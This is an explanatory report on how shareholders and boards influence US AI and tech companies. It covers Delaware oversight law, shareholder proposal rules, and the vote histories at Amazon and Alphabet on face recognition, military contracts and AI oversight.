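# Shareholder pressure and board oversight at AI companies: safety and military contracts

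## How shareholders and boards can influence an AI company

A company's shareholders and directors can change what its managers do, shareholders through pressure and directors through board oversight. At AI companies, the disputes have mostly concerned sales to armed forces and how carefully a company handles the safety of its own systems. Military work is one business among many for large listed firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent). For Palantir, selling data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies is a core business. OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI models and grew with private funding. All of these companies are US corporations, and US corporate law gives directors and shareholders very unequal roles.

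### Who decides what

State law determines most of how power is divided inside a US corporation, and Delaware's law matters most. About 65% of S&P 500 companies had Delaware charters in 2024, according to *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer. The board of directors has the power to manage the company and delegates daily operations to officers. Shareholders vote on a few matters, namely who sits on the board, changes to the charter, mergers and executive pay, but not on whether to sell software to an army.

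Often the question does not reach the board either. William Allen (1996), then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, observed in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that the law requires directors to authorize only the most significant acts, such as a merger or the appointment of a chief executive. Officers and employees make nearly all other decisions, which at a company of Amazon's size can include a contract with a defence ministry.

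If shareholders challenge such a decision in court, the business judgment rule limits judges to reviewing how the directors reached it, not whether it was right. Allen wrote that directors are not liable for a decision a judge considers "stupid" or even "egregious" if they followed a rational process or made a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests. In his view, shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors.

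The rule would protect a board that turned down a Pentagon contract because it expected to lose engineers or customers about as well as a board that accepted one. It also covers decisions to dismiss a chief executive. In *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a 2026 ruling about a supermarket group, the Delaware Court of Chancery sided with directors who had suspended and then dismissed the chief executive, because the directors had acted in good faith.

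Boards do much of their work in committees, which are small groups of directors with written responsibilities. Federal law requires certain committees of listed companies to consist entirely of directors independent of management, but it has no equivalent requirement for a safety committee. A board can choose to create one and decide whether it only receives reports or can also hold back a product.

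Two departures from the standard corporation are common among AI companies. One is multi-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others, usually to keep founders in control. At Meta, for example, the public buys shares with one vote each, while insiders hold shares with ten. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, put Mark Zuckerberg's holding at 13.6% of the equity, which gave him a majority of the votes. Because the founder of such a company decides every ballot, support among outside holders is more informative than the overall result. This is the share of votes for a proposal once the votes of controlling insiders are removed.

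The other is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. It protects directors who make an informed, disinterested choice that a sensible person could approve, and it lets only shareholders above a certain stake sue over how directors strike the balance. The form therefore gives directors more room to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

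### The tools, roughly in order of force

Shareholders can talk privately with management at little expense beyond staff time. A large fund can usually get a meeting with senior executives or the chair of the board, but someone with a few thousand dollars of stock usually cannot. The company doesn't have to act on these talks, and outsiders rarely learn what either side conceded.

An advisory proposal puts a request to a vote of all shareholders. Filing one requires a small shareholding and some paperwork, and can oblige the company to print the request in its own voting materials and respond to it. The board does not have to act on the request, even if a majority votes for it.

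Anyone with voting shares can vote against a director for free, which threatens the director's seat. The strength of that threat depends on the company's election rules. Under Delaware's default rule, an unopposed director needs only one vote to win. Many large companies have adopted a majority standard instead. A director who falls short must then normally offer to resign, but the rest of the board can reject the offer.

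In a contest for board seats, an investor nominates rival candidates and campaigns for them with its own lawyers, filings and mailings, which commonly costs millions of dollars. Federal rules now require both sides to use a universal proxy card, which lists all the candidates together so that shareholders can choose some from each side. Such a contest is the only tool that can replace a majority of directors against their will. A dissident who wins one or two seats gets information and a voice in board decisions, and owes the company the same duties as every other director.

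Shareholders can also inspect a company's books and records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Amendments in 2025 narrowed this right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders pay legal fees, which are higher if the company resists. The company doesn't have to change anything as a result, but the records may support a lawsuit.

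In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues a company's directors or officers on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Since the decision to sue normally belongs to the board, the plaintiff must first show that a majority of directors could not consider the matter impartially. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a suit over contaminated ice cream, shows how close the count can be. The plaintiff needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors of the manufacturer, Blue Bell, before he could proceed against two of its executives, and the lower court found only seven. Delaware's Supreme Court added an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him. A successful suit can recover money and change a board's procedures, but a court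 will not use it to choose the company's customers.

An investor who puts money into a private company can negotiate for a board seat, a veto over specified decisions or a right to information, and can enforce whatever rights the contract grants. The investor has this bargaining power only while the company needs its money and cannot get it elsewhere on easier terms. AI developers spend heavily on computing and raise capital often, so investors have repeated chances to negotiate. When many investors are competing to join a funding round, though, few will risk being left out by insisting on a safety clause.

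Finally, shareholders can sell their shares, or divest. The seller gives up any future gains and, more importantly here, its vote. A sale on the stock market takes no money from the company, because another investor buys the shares. A large seller may push down the share price, or embarrass the company by giving its reasons. But it cannot stop the conduct it objected to, and the buyer may well care less about that conduct.

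### An ordinary shareholder proposal, from filing to vote

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 14a-8 governs advisory shareholder proposals. It applies to companies whose shares trade on a national exchange and to some other widely held companies, so most private AI developers fall outside it. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would abolish the rule.

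An investor who wants a cloud company to report on how armies use its services can submit a shareholder proposal if she has held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one, according to the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020). She cannot combine her shares with another investor's to qualify, and each co-filer must meet a threshold alone. She may submit one proposal per meeting and must offer times to talk with the company between 10 and 30 days after she files. The proposal and its supporting argument may total up to 500 words, according to Carpenter Wellington's *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements*.

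Almost all shareholder proposals are precatory, meaning that they are advisory requests. This is because the SEC long ago concluded that state law generally forbids shareholders to order a company to act, except by amending its bylaws.

The company can now offer her something, such as fuller disclosure, in return for withdrawing the proposal. It can look for technical defects in proof of ownership or timing, which the National Law Review recommends companies do first. Or it can argue that the proposal falls under one of the rule's 13 substantive exclusions, which include personal grievances and conflicts with management's own proposals. To leave a proposal out, a company must notify the SEC and explain why. It customarily also asks for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if the proposal stays off the ballot. The letter is not binding, but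 in practice it has usually determined whether a proposal reaches a vote.

The exclusion that matters most for military sales dates from 1954 and lets a company omit shareholder proposals about its "ordinary business operations." Read literally, it would cover nearly every proposal, including those about military sales, since choosing customers is an ordinary part of business. The first serious dispute over this was about napalm. Around 1970, a group of doctors who owned shares in Dow Chemical asked the company to stop making napalm for use in the Vietnam War. Dow invoked both the ordinary-business exclusion and another, since dropped, for political and social causes. SEC staff let Dow omit the proposal, and the Commission upheld that decision without saying which exclusion applied, according to the Congressional Research Service. A federal appeals court sent the case back to the SEC. Dow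 then put the proposal to a vote, where it received under 3%, and the Supreme Court declared the case moot in 1972.

The SEC acknowledged in 1998 that "ordinary business" had become a term of art, and the courts have shaped its meaning through costly litigation. Broadly, a company may exclude a proposal about day-to-day management, but not one that focuses on a significant social policy issue, unless it tries to micromanage. A request for a report on human rights risks in military contracts has a fair chance of surviving that test, while a demand to cancel a named contract by June has much less chance. Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025) describes how SEC staff periodically change their interpretation. In 2021 they stopped considering whether a social issue was significant for the particular company, and in 2025 they started considering it again.

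If the proposal goes forward, the company includes it in the proxy statement it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting, usually with a statement from the board urging them to vote against it. Proxy advisers, firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis, recommend how investors should vote. Shareholders then vote, most of them before the meeting.

If a shareholder proposal gets too little support, the company may refuse proposals on substantially the same subject for three years after the latest vote. To avoid this, a proposal needs 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second, and 25% the third time or later. (Before the 2020 amendments, the figures were 3%, 6% and 10%.) So a proposal that draws 12% can return once, but if it draws 12% again, the company may refuse it. Insiders' votes count toward these percentages, which makes the thresholds harder to reach where founders hold most of the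 votes.

### The duty to oversee

The oversight duty binds directors, unlike a shareholder vote. It comes from the Caremark case. Federal prosecutors accused Caremark, a health-care company, of paying doctors to refer patients. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders brought a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors, arguing that the directors should have been monitoring the company.

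Allen thought the claim extremely weak. The board had outside auditors, an ethics committee and lawyers who advised that the contracts were lawful. He approved a settlement that gave the shareholders little more than a new compliance committee that had to meet four times a year. His lasting contribution was a legal standard under which directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting important information to them, and are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight. He defended this high bar by arguing that a lower one would keep qualified people off boards.

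The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the standard for board oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. A plaintiff can win by showing that the directors set up no reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either is bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty. This matters because a company's charter can excuse directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

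Plaintiffs usually lose, and early, because boards nearly always have some oversight system, and arguing that it should have been better is not enough. In *Stone*, the bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, but its board had set up procedures to prevent the violations. Judges also dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors after billions of dollars in subprime losses, and another against General Motors' directors after customers had died.

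A listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people and led Blue Bell, which made almost nothing but ice cream, to recall every product. According to the complaint, regulators had found failings at its plants from 2009 onward, and the company received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. Yet the board had no system for monitoring food safety: no committee, no regular time set aside for it and no rule requiring management to report on it. The minutes for 2014 contain no discussion of listeria. The directors answered that the company had to meet federal and state food rules and that inspectors visited regularly. Strine replied that this showed only that management followed routine requirements, not that the board monitored food safety. Because food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, the board had to make some effort of its own to monitor it.

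Two years later, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to oversee aircraft safety. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of cases that began with a "corporate trauma" over product safety. The rulings in *Marchand* and *Boeing* let the plaintiffs proceed but did not find the directors liable. In *Boeing*, this was enough to lead to a $237.5 million settlement, which the directors' insurers paid. In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware courts held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, so an executive in charge of safety could face a similar claim, as well as the board.

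An AI developer whose whole business is one family of models looks much like Blue Bell. If a model caused deaths and the board's minutes contained nothing about dangerous capabilities, a plaintiff would have a serious argument. At Amazon or Microsoft, where AI is one of several lines of business, it would be harder to argue that a particular AI risk was "mission critical". A lawful sale to an army would be harder still to challenge, because the board's duty is to keep itself informed, chiefly about compliance with the law, and a board that hears about the contract, considers it and signs has met that duty. The cases have had a wider effect on record-keeping. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to document their safety oversight in a form they can produce when shareholders demand records, though some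 of that documentation will serve as legal protection rather than reflect real oversight.

### Why an investor might press for restraint, and why others object

The most conventional reason for shareholders to press a company about safety or military contracts is to protect its value. A military contract can bring lawsuits, staff departures or lost customers, and a serious safety failure could cost far more than the precautions would have. An investor who argues this way shares management's stated goal and disagrees only about the size of the risk.

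A second argument concerns the investor's other holdings. A pension fund or index fund that owns shares in nearly every listed company, known as a "universal owner", bears the costs that one company imposes on the others. If an AI developer skimps on security and its model helps criminals attack banks and hospitals, the developer's shareholders may profit while the universal owner loses money. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon has similarly argued that diversified fund managers should press companies over risks to the whole market, which diversification cannot remove.

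James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued to turn this reasoning into a legal duty. He pointed out that institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares and that many of them must diversify by law. He argued that Meta's directors should therefore run the company for the good of diversified investors, which in practice means for the economy as a whole. Laster dismissed the suit because Delaware directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, as they have since courts first treated directors as fiduciaries. Founders who prefer McRitchie's model can write it into a company's charter, and the ruling does not restrict how a universal owner may vote. The argument also has a practical weakness, because a diversified investor shares in whatever AI adds to the profits of other companies and may on balance want AI sooner.

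Other investors object to some work on moral grounds. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offer a theoretical basis for this position, arguing that companies should maximize their shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, rather than market value alone. Their case is strongest where a harm costs less to avoid than to repair afterwards. For example, a shareholder who dislikes a company's low charitable giving can donate her dividends, but she cannot undo an air strike that way.

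Critics answer that shareholders should not decide such things, because they have only a fraction of the information management has and cannot see what classified contracts contain. Elected governments set defence policy, and a fund manager who opposes a weapons contract votes with other people's savings, though many of those people may support the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service records the wider complaint that many shareholder proposals pursue political ends unrelated to shareholder value and distract management at some expense. The SEC's staff similarly advised in 1945 that "other forums exist" for general political questions.

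That advice concerned proposals about tax and antitrust law, which no company could change. Six years later, a shareholder asked the Greyhound bus company to consider ending segregated seating on its own buses, and the staff treated the proposal as the same kind of request and rejected it. That decision is hard to defend now. A proposal about what a company sells, and to whom, is closer to the Greyhound case than to a campaign about taxes. The argument about expertise is stronger, but its weight depends on which tool shareholders use. They need no security clearance to ask for a report on how a board reviews its military customers. They would need to know far more than most of them do to choose those customers through a board majority or a veto in a financing agreement.

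## Amazon: repeated votes on sales to police and governments

Amazon has a single class of stock with one vote per share, so its founder, Jeff Bezos, cannot defeat a shareholder proposal on his own, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. Bezos controlled about 16% of Amazon's shares in 2019, according to GeekWire. Shareholders voted every year from 2019 until 2024 on proposals about the company's sales to police forces and governments, and all of the proposals failed.

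### From a letter to the ballot

The campaign began with Rekognition, a face recognition service sold by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its customers included law enforcement agencies in Oregon and Florida. The *Letter from shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018), which the Business and Human Rights Centre posted that June, came from 19 investors, mostly small ethical funds and religious orders. In the copy on the ACLU's website, they call on Amazon to stop expanding, developing and marketing Rekognition for all governments until its directors can show that they have overseen the risks and adopted rules to protect people's rights.

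In January 2019 some of the same group sought a shareholder vote. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order, and four co-filers submitted a proposal in an effort organized by the nonprofit Open MIC (Fortune, *Activist Shareholders Push Amazon to Stop Selling Facial Recognition Software*, 2019). They wanted Amazon to stop selling facial recognition technology to government agencies until its board determined that the technology did not contribute to "actual or potential violations of civil and human rights" (quoted in The Register, 2019). Harrington Investments, a California fund manager, filed a milder proposal requesting an independent study of whether Rekognition threatened privacy or civil rights, how far Amazon marketed it to foreign governments, and what financial risks resulted.

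Amazon asked SEC staff for a no-action letter covering both proposals. Among other arguments, it said Harrington's proposal duplicated the sisters'. Harrington replied that the sisters sought a prohibition and he sought disclosure, and the staff refused to let Amazon exclude his proposal as a duplicate, according to Jim Hamilton's securities regulation blog (2019). The staff also rejected Amazon's other arguments on March 28. Amazon then appealed to the full Commission and lost again within a week, according to Open MIC's *A Win for Shareholders*.

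### The votes

The percentages below for 2020 to 2025 come from the filings Amazon reports its voting results in, *Form 8-K* (2020) and its equivalents for 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The 2019 figures use vote counts that GeekWire copied from Amazon's filing, and the 2026 figures are from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The calculations leave out abstentions, which Amazon counts as votes against. The last column excludes Bezos's shares for 2019, following Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*, and all insiders' shares for 2020, following SOC Investment Group (2020), a labor-linked investor organization. Dashes mark missing figures.

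| Year | Request | In favour | Without insiders' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Halt sales of face recognition to government agencies, pending a board finding | 2.5% | about 3% |
| 2019 | Independent study of Rekognition | 28.2% | 37% |
| 2020 | Report on "customer use of certain technologies" | 32.1% | 40.4% |
| 2020 | Report on "potential customer misuse of certain technologies" | 32.0% | 40.3% |
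| 2021 | Report on customer due diligence | 35.3% | – |
| 2021 | Report on "customer use of certain technologies" (Rekognition) | 34.3% | – |
| 2022 | Report on customer due diligence | 40.3% | – |
| 2022 | Report on "customer use of certain technologies" (Rekognition) | 40.7% | – |
| 2023 | Report on customer due diligence | – | – |
| 2024 | Report on customer due diligence | 16.8% | – |
| 2024 | Report on "customer use of certain technologies" (Rekognition) | 19.1% | – |
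| 2024 | Additional board committee to oversee AI | 9.7% | – |
| 2025 | Assessment of board structure for oversight of AI | 10.3% | – |
| 2025 | Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings | 10.8% | – |
| 2026 | Report on data centers' impact on climate commitments | 18.4% | – |
| 2026 | Advisory council of workers on AI | 0.001% | – |

At the 2022 peak, support among outside shareholders was probably close to half. Based on the 2020 figures, insiders held about 75 million voting shares. If they still held that many in 2022, the proposal for a Rekognition study won about 51% of the outside vote, or slightly less if they had sold some since 2020.

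Two years later, support for both customer proposals had fallen by more than half. Some of this was part of a wider decline in support for proposals at Amazon. Support for a report on warehouse conditions, for example, fell from 44.0% to 31.2%, and support for one on lobbying fell from 47.3% to 29.7%. But support for the customer proposals fell further. Some investors thought Amazon had already done enough. AllianceBernstein (2022), a large asset manager, voted for the Rekognition study, but the following year AllianceBernstein (2023) opposed the due diligence report because Amazon's recent actions "largely address" the request.

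The subject had also become more divisive. By 2024 the lead filer was a Baptist mission society, and its request now covered violations of international humanitarian law, the law that governs war. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), which presented the filers' case, discussed at length Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with Amazon and Google. JLens, an investor group affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal. The vote totals don't show how much each of these influences contributed.

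### Why a report wins votes that a ban does not

At the 2019 meeting, the same shareholders voted on two proposals about the same product, which makes the results unusually easy to compare. The proposal for a study received more than eleven times as many votes as the proposal to halt sales, even though the board could have ended the halt by finding that the technology did not contribute to rights violations.

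The voting rules of large investors probably explain much of the difference. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, will consider supporting a well-founded request for "reasonable disclosure" when a company publishes too little, but won't support a proposal that appears to "impose a strategy." A fund with such a rule can be very concerned about Rekognition and still vote only for the study.

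Shareholders may also vote for a report while disagreeing about what it would find. An investor who believes Rekognition is harmless may want a study to settle the matter. The share of shareholders who wanted Amazon to sell less was therefore smaller than the 28% vote for a report. It was probably larger than the 2.5%, because some who favored restraint will have thought a shareholder vote was the wrong way to get it.

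The proposal to halt sales also fell short of the 3% it then needed to return to the ballot, and the sisters changed their request. By 2022 they were lead filers of the due diligence proposal, according to the ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors. As worded in ICCR's *Customer Due Diligence* (2022), the proposal requested an independent report on whether customers' use of Amazon's surveillance, computer vision or cloud storage products contributed to human rights violations. It covered far more of Amazon's business than the proposed halt had, including ordinary data storage for armies, and it won 40.3% of the vote. Part of the sisters' gain reflected a broader rise in support, since the vote for the Rekognition study also grew by 12 points over those three years, but most of it came from asking for information instead of a halt.

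### Amazon's reply

Amazon's board opposed all of these proposals. In its 2024 proxy statement, the board cited Amazon's contracts with customers, an Acceptable Use Policy that prohibits certain uses of AWS, and the directors' own reviews of Rekognition and of Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business. It also wrote that AWS had "never received a single verified report" of the kind of misuse the filers feared.

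That last argument is weak on its own because police and intelligence agencies rarely publish how they use a tool, and the people they misidentify may never learn which company's software was involved. The ICCR quoted the head of AWS as saying that he didn't think the company knew how many police departments used Rekognition. Investor Advocates for Social Justice objected that no independent party checks whether customers obey the policy, and that Amazon carried out a human rights assessment of its devices in 2020 but never published it. Amazon could reasonably reply that a cloud provider able to inspect everything its customers do would create a privacy problem. But the filers wanted a description of how Amazon vets its customers, which it could provide without reading anyone's data.

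The board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee is responsible for this oversight. According to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), the committee monitors policies on corporate social responsibility and related risks, including those in the company's dealings with customers. Assigning this task to a committee in writing makes an oversight lawsuit against the directors hard to win, but it gives shareholders little information about whether Amazon has ever turned away a government customer.

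### What caused the 2020 pause

In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely, according to *Rekognition*, an entry in the investor network PRI's database of shareholder proposals. This is the only large change in Amazon's conduct that the filers could point to. The timing seems to support their case, because the suspension came about two weeks after the May 27 annual meeting, where about a third of votes went to the two customer proposals.

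However, the largest protests against police violence in decades took place in the same two weeks. A police officer had murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis two days before the meeting, after most shareholders had voted. Public anger had grown much more than support for the proposal, which had risen only about four points since 2019, when a similar result had not led to a pause.

Other pressures had been building for longer. Researchers had found that the service made more errors on darker skin, and members of Congress were asking questions, as Dastin reported in *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote* (2019). The researchers' findings probably mattered a good deal in June 2020 because they linked a technical fault directly to the protesters' complaints. But Amazon had known about them for over a year and had kept selling the service.

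Google declined to sell face recognition for surveillance in December 2018, as a civil liberties coalition noted in a letter published by the ACLU, but Amazon did not follow. In June 2020 IBM left the business altogether and Microsoft refused to sell to police until there was a federal law, according to PRI. IBM's announcement came first, so by the time Amazon acted, it would lose little business to competitors by pausing and would have stood out if it had kept selling. The prospect of legislation helps explain why Amazon suspended sales for one year, since senators from both parties had introduced a bill on commercial face recognition in 2019 and the company may have expected new rules soon. Employees had protested too, notably over AWS's links with immigration enforcement, but Amazon kept that business, which suggests that staff pressure was not enough by itself.

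Amazon's actions are the best evidence that the votes were not the main cause of its decision to halt sales to one group of government customers. The halt was close to a step that 97.5% of votes had rejected in 2019. Amazon did not commission the independent study that about a third of votes supported, and investors were still requesting it in 2024. A board responding mainly to its shareholders would have commissioned the study and continued the sales. The shareholders who filed the proposals may still have contributed indirectly, by obliging the directors to prepare an answer on Rekognition every spring, so that they knew the risk well when it suddenly became urgent. No public record shows how much this mattered.

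The moratorium covered only police use in criminal investigations, so other government agencies could still buy Rekognition. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition to search lawfully acquired images for content such as weapons and nudity. Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach of its moratorium, but did not explain how the FBI would use the service.

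### Military sales and AI oversight, 2024 to 2026

The proposal for a due diligence report received 16.8% of the vote in 2024, short of the 25% it needed to return to the ballot in later years. That result would have met the 10% threshold in place before the 2020 amendments.

The Baptist society reworded its proposal for the 2026 meeting, requesting a report on whether Amazon's sales of AI and cloud services were consistent with its Responsible AI Approach, published principles that include fairness, privacy and safety. The supporting argument, reproduced in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, named Israel's military and the US Department of Homeland Security as customers whose conduct appeared to conflict with those principles. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reported that Amazon's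 lawyers said the company could exclude the proposal because it addressed substantially the same subject as the earlier ones. The SEC sent a letter of no objection on January 30, but by then it had largely stopped judging such disputes and sent these letters on request.

The SEC did not intervene in 2026, and Amazon left out all seven proposals it wanted to exclude. A year earlier it had tried to exclude twelve, but four of them still reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis. Amazon told the Business and Human Rights Centre in *Amazon.com responded to 'Retreat or respect?' report* (2026) that its process was the same as in earlier years. That may well be true, since the change was in the SEC's role. Manifest, in *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*, thought the SEC might have let Amazon exclude the Baptists' proposal anyway because of the earlier vote.

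Some investors responded by campaigning against directors. They held the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee mainly responsible for the exclusions and pointed out that it had consisted of the board's three longest-serving independent directors (PRI, *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)*, 2026). Barchart (2026) reported that every nominee won a majority in May.

Amazon's shareholders did not vote on military sales in 2025 or 2026, and the AI proposals they did vote on drew little support. In 2024 one filer proposed a new committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI, and in 2025 another proposed that the board assess whether its structure was suited to overseeing AI. Each proposal got about a tenth of the vote. Glass Lewis concludes from results like these, and from the 0.001% for a workers' advisory council in 2026, that investors are reluctant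 to tell boards how to organize themselves. The 2026 result is weaker evidence for that conclusion, because a warehouse worker presented the council proposal from the floor of the meeting. It was not in Amazon's proxy statement, so shareholders who voted in advance could not vote for it.

The AI request with the most support in 2026, at 18.4%, was about whether data centers would stop Amazon from meeting its climate targets. SOC Investment Group says in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has filed a proposal for the 2027 meeting asking Amazon to disclose how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much it would need to earn a competitive return on its spending.

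## Alphabet: proposals at a company its founders control

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, can together outvote all the other shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet has two publicly traded classes of stock, Class A with one vote per share and Class C with none. Insiders hold almost all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. In April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), although together they owned about 6% of the company's shares. Google grants its employees Class C stock, so the staff who have protested against its military work get no votes from those grants.

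The published totals therefore don't show whether a proposal lost because of the founders or because hardly anyone wanted it.

### Military work and the board's part in it

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone and satellite imagery, and Google worked on it as a subcontractor. Employees protested publicly in 2018, and Google decided not to seek another contract when the first expired, according to a 2022 shareholder proposal reproduced in PRI's *Report on Policies Regarding Military and Militarized Policing Agencies*. Google also published its AI Principles in 2018, pledging not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge did not rule out other military work. No public record shows whether Alphabet's directors made either decision, approved it or only heard about it.

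In 2020 Alphabet added oversight of civil and human rights to the charter of its board's audit committee. In April 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to move government computing to the cloud, with the armed forces among its users. Alphabet has not disclosed whether the audit committee reviewed the contract. In October 2021 nearly 700 employees signed a public letter opposing the contract.

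Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) cites later press reports that Google expanded its services to Israel's defence ministry and armed forces after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Some of these reports suggest that the Nimbus contract limits Google's ability to restrict how Israel uses the technology. Zevin, a fund manager, was arguing for a proposal it had filed, and its account of Nimbus is second-hand.

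Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledge from its AI Principles in February 2025. Zevin objected that Google had replaced a fixed limit with case-by-case discretion, so investors could not tell when it would turn down a contract. The Canadian investor group SHARE, in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), added that shareholders could not tell whether the board had known about the change. In its replies to that year's AI proposals, Alphabet said the AI Principles still guided its work and did not mention the removal.

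Google made further agreements with the Pentagon in 2026, and its staff protested again. In April hundreds of employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse to make the company's AI tools available for classified military work, Zevin Asset Management reported. (Zevin also lists Project Maven as current work, without mentioning that Google let its original contract lapse.)

Alphabet says that its full board oversees business strategy, sales plans and policy, and that AI comes up "regularly and extensively" at board meetings. The board met eight times in 2025, and directors may well have discussed the Pentagon at some of those meetings. But the company doesn't disclose which contracts go to the board or what would trigger a review. The board's most visible action on military customers has been to advise shareholders to vote against proposals about them.

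### The proposals and the votes

Most of the percentages below come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis that takes its vote counts from Alphabet's Form 8-K. The 2022 result and the 2025 result on conflict areas come from PRI, and the 2023 result uses the counts in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023). Only some of these calculations include abstentions, which changes the figures checked here by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

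| Year | Request | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Report on policies toward military and "militarized policing" agencies | 9.22% |
| 2023 | Equal voting rights for all shares | 30.8% |
| 2025 | Report on military, surveillance and censorship uses in conflict areas | 4.50% |
| 2025 | Equal voting rights for all shares | 30.63% |
| 2025 | Report on AI data usage | 12.31% |
| 2026 | Equal voting rights for all shares | 31.10% |
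| 2026 | Report on AI data usage | 12.21% |
| 2026 | Assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% |
| 2026 | Report on governance of user and cloud customers' data | 6.01% |
| 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% |

Gabriel Schubiner, a Google employee, presented the 2022 request on military and policing contracts in a recorded message. The filers requested a report reassessing the company's policies on such work and suggested that the report consider avoiding military contracts altogether. Kathryn Hall, a Google vice president, told the meeting that the company's existing processes and its openness about them made the report unnecessary, and that the company was proud to work with the US government and military. The Jerusalem Post reported 55.3 million votes for the request and 544.7 million against, which matches PRI's percentage.

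Another proposal at the same meeting called for a human rights assessment of Google's plans for cloud centers in countries with poor rights records, such as Saudi Arabia. It also failed, but 57.6% of independent shareholders supported it, according to the digital rights group SMEX (2022). The military request received much less support, likely in part because it raised the possibility of giving up a whole class of customers, and large investors are wary of proposals that seem to set strategy, as the votes at Amazon also showed.

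The 2025 request was more cautious. As worded in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*, it sought an independent report on how Alphabet determines whether customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributes to human rights harms in such areas. It did not suggest that Google give up any customer, yet it won only 4.50% of the vote. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis had recommended voting against it, which probably reduced its support.

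None of the ten shareholder proposals on the 2026 ballot was specifically about military use. The closest, from Zevin, asked for a report on the risks from gaps in Alphabet's control over data processed through its services, including the risk that governments would use Google's cloud for "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting". Its supporting statement named Project Nimbus. Zevin may have presented the subject as data governance for a practical reason, because the 2025 request had received 4.50%, below the 5% resubmission threshold, and Alphabet could have excluded it if it were filed again. The proxy statement lists only proposals that reached the ballot, so it does not show whether Alphabet excluded a more direct proposal or a filer withdrew one. The SEC had largely stopped judging exclusions that year.

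### Separating the founders' votes from the rest

Suppose insiders cast a share *c* of all votes and oppose a proposal that wins a share *p*. Every vote in favor must then come from outside holders, who cast the remaining 1 − *c*. Support among outside holders is therefore:

*p* / (1 − *c*)

Alphabet's directors and executive officers held 7.71 billion votes in April 2026, or 54.3% of the company's total votes. The formula uses their share of the votes cast, which is higher because many outside shareholders did not vote. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes for, against or in abstention, so if the directors and officers voted all their shares, *c* was 7.71 / 12.37, or 62.3%.

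Outside holders cast the other 37.7% of votes, so a proposal the insiders opposed could win no more than that. Any proposal that won more than about 18.9% had the support of most outside votes. Of the ten proposals, only equal voting did, with 31.10% of all votes, or 82.5% of outside votes (31.10 ÷ 37.7).

| 2026 proposal | All votes | Without directors' and officers' votes | Without any Class B votes |
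|---|---|---|---|
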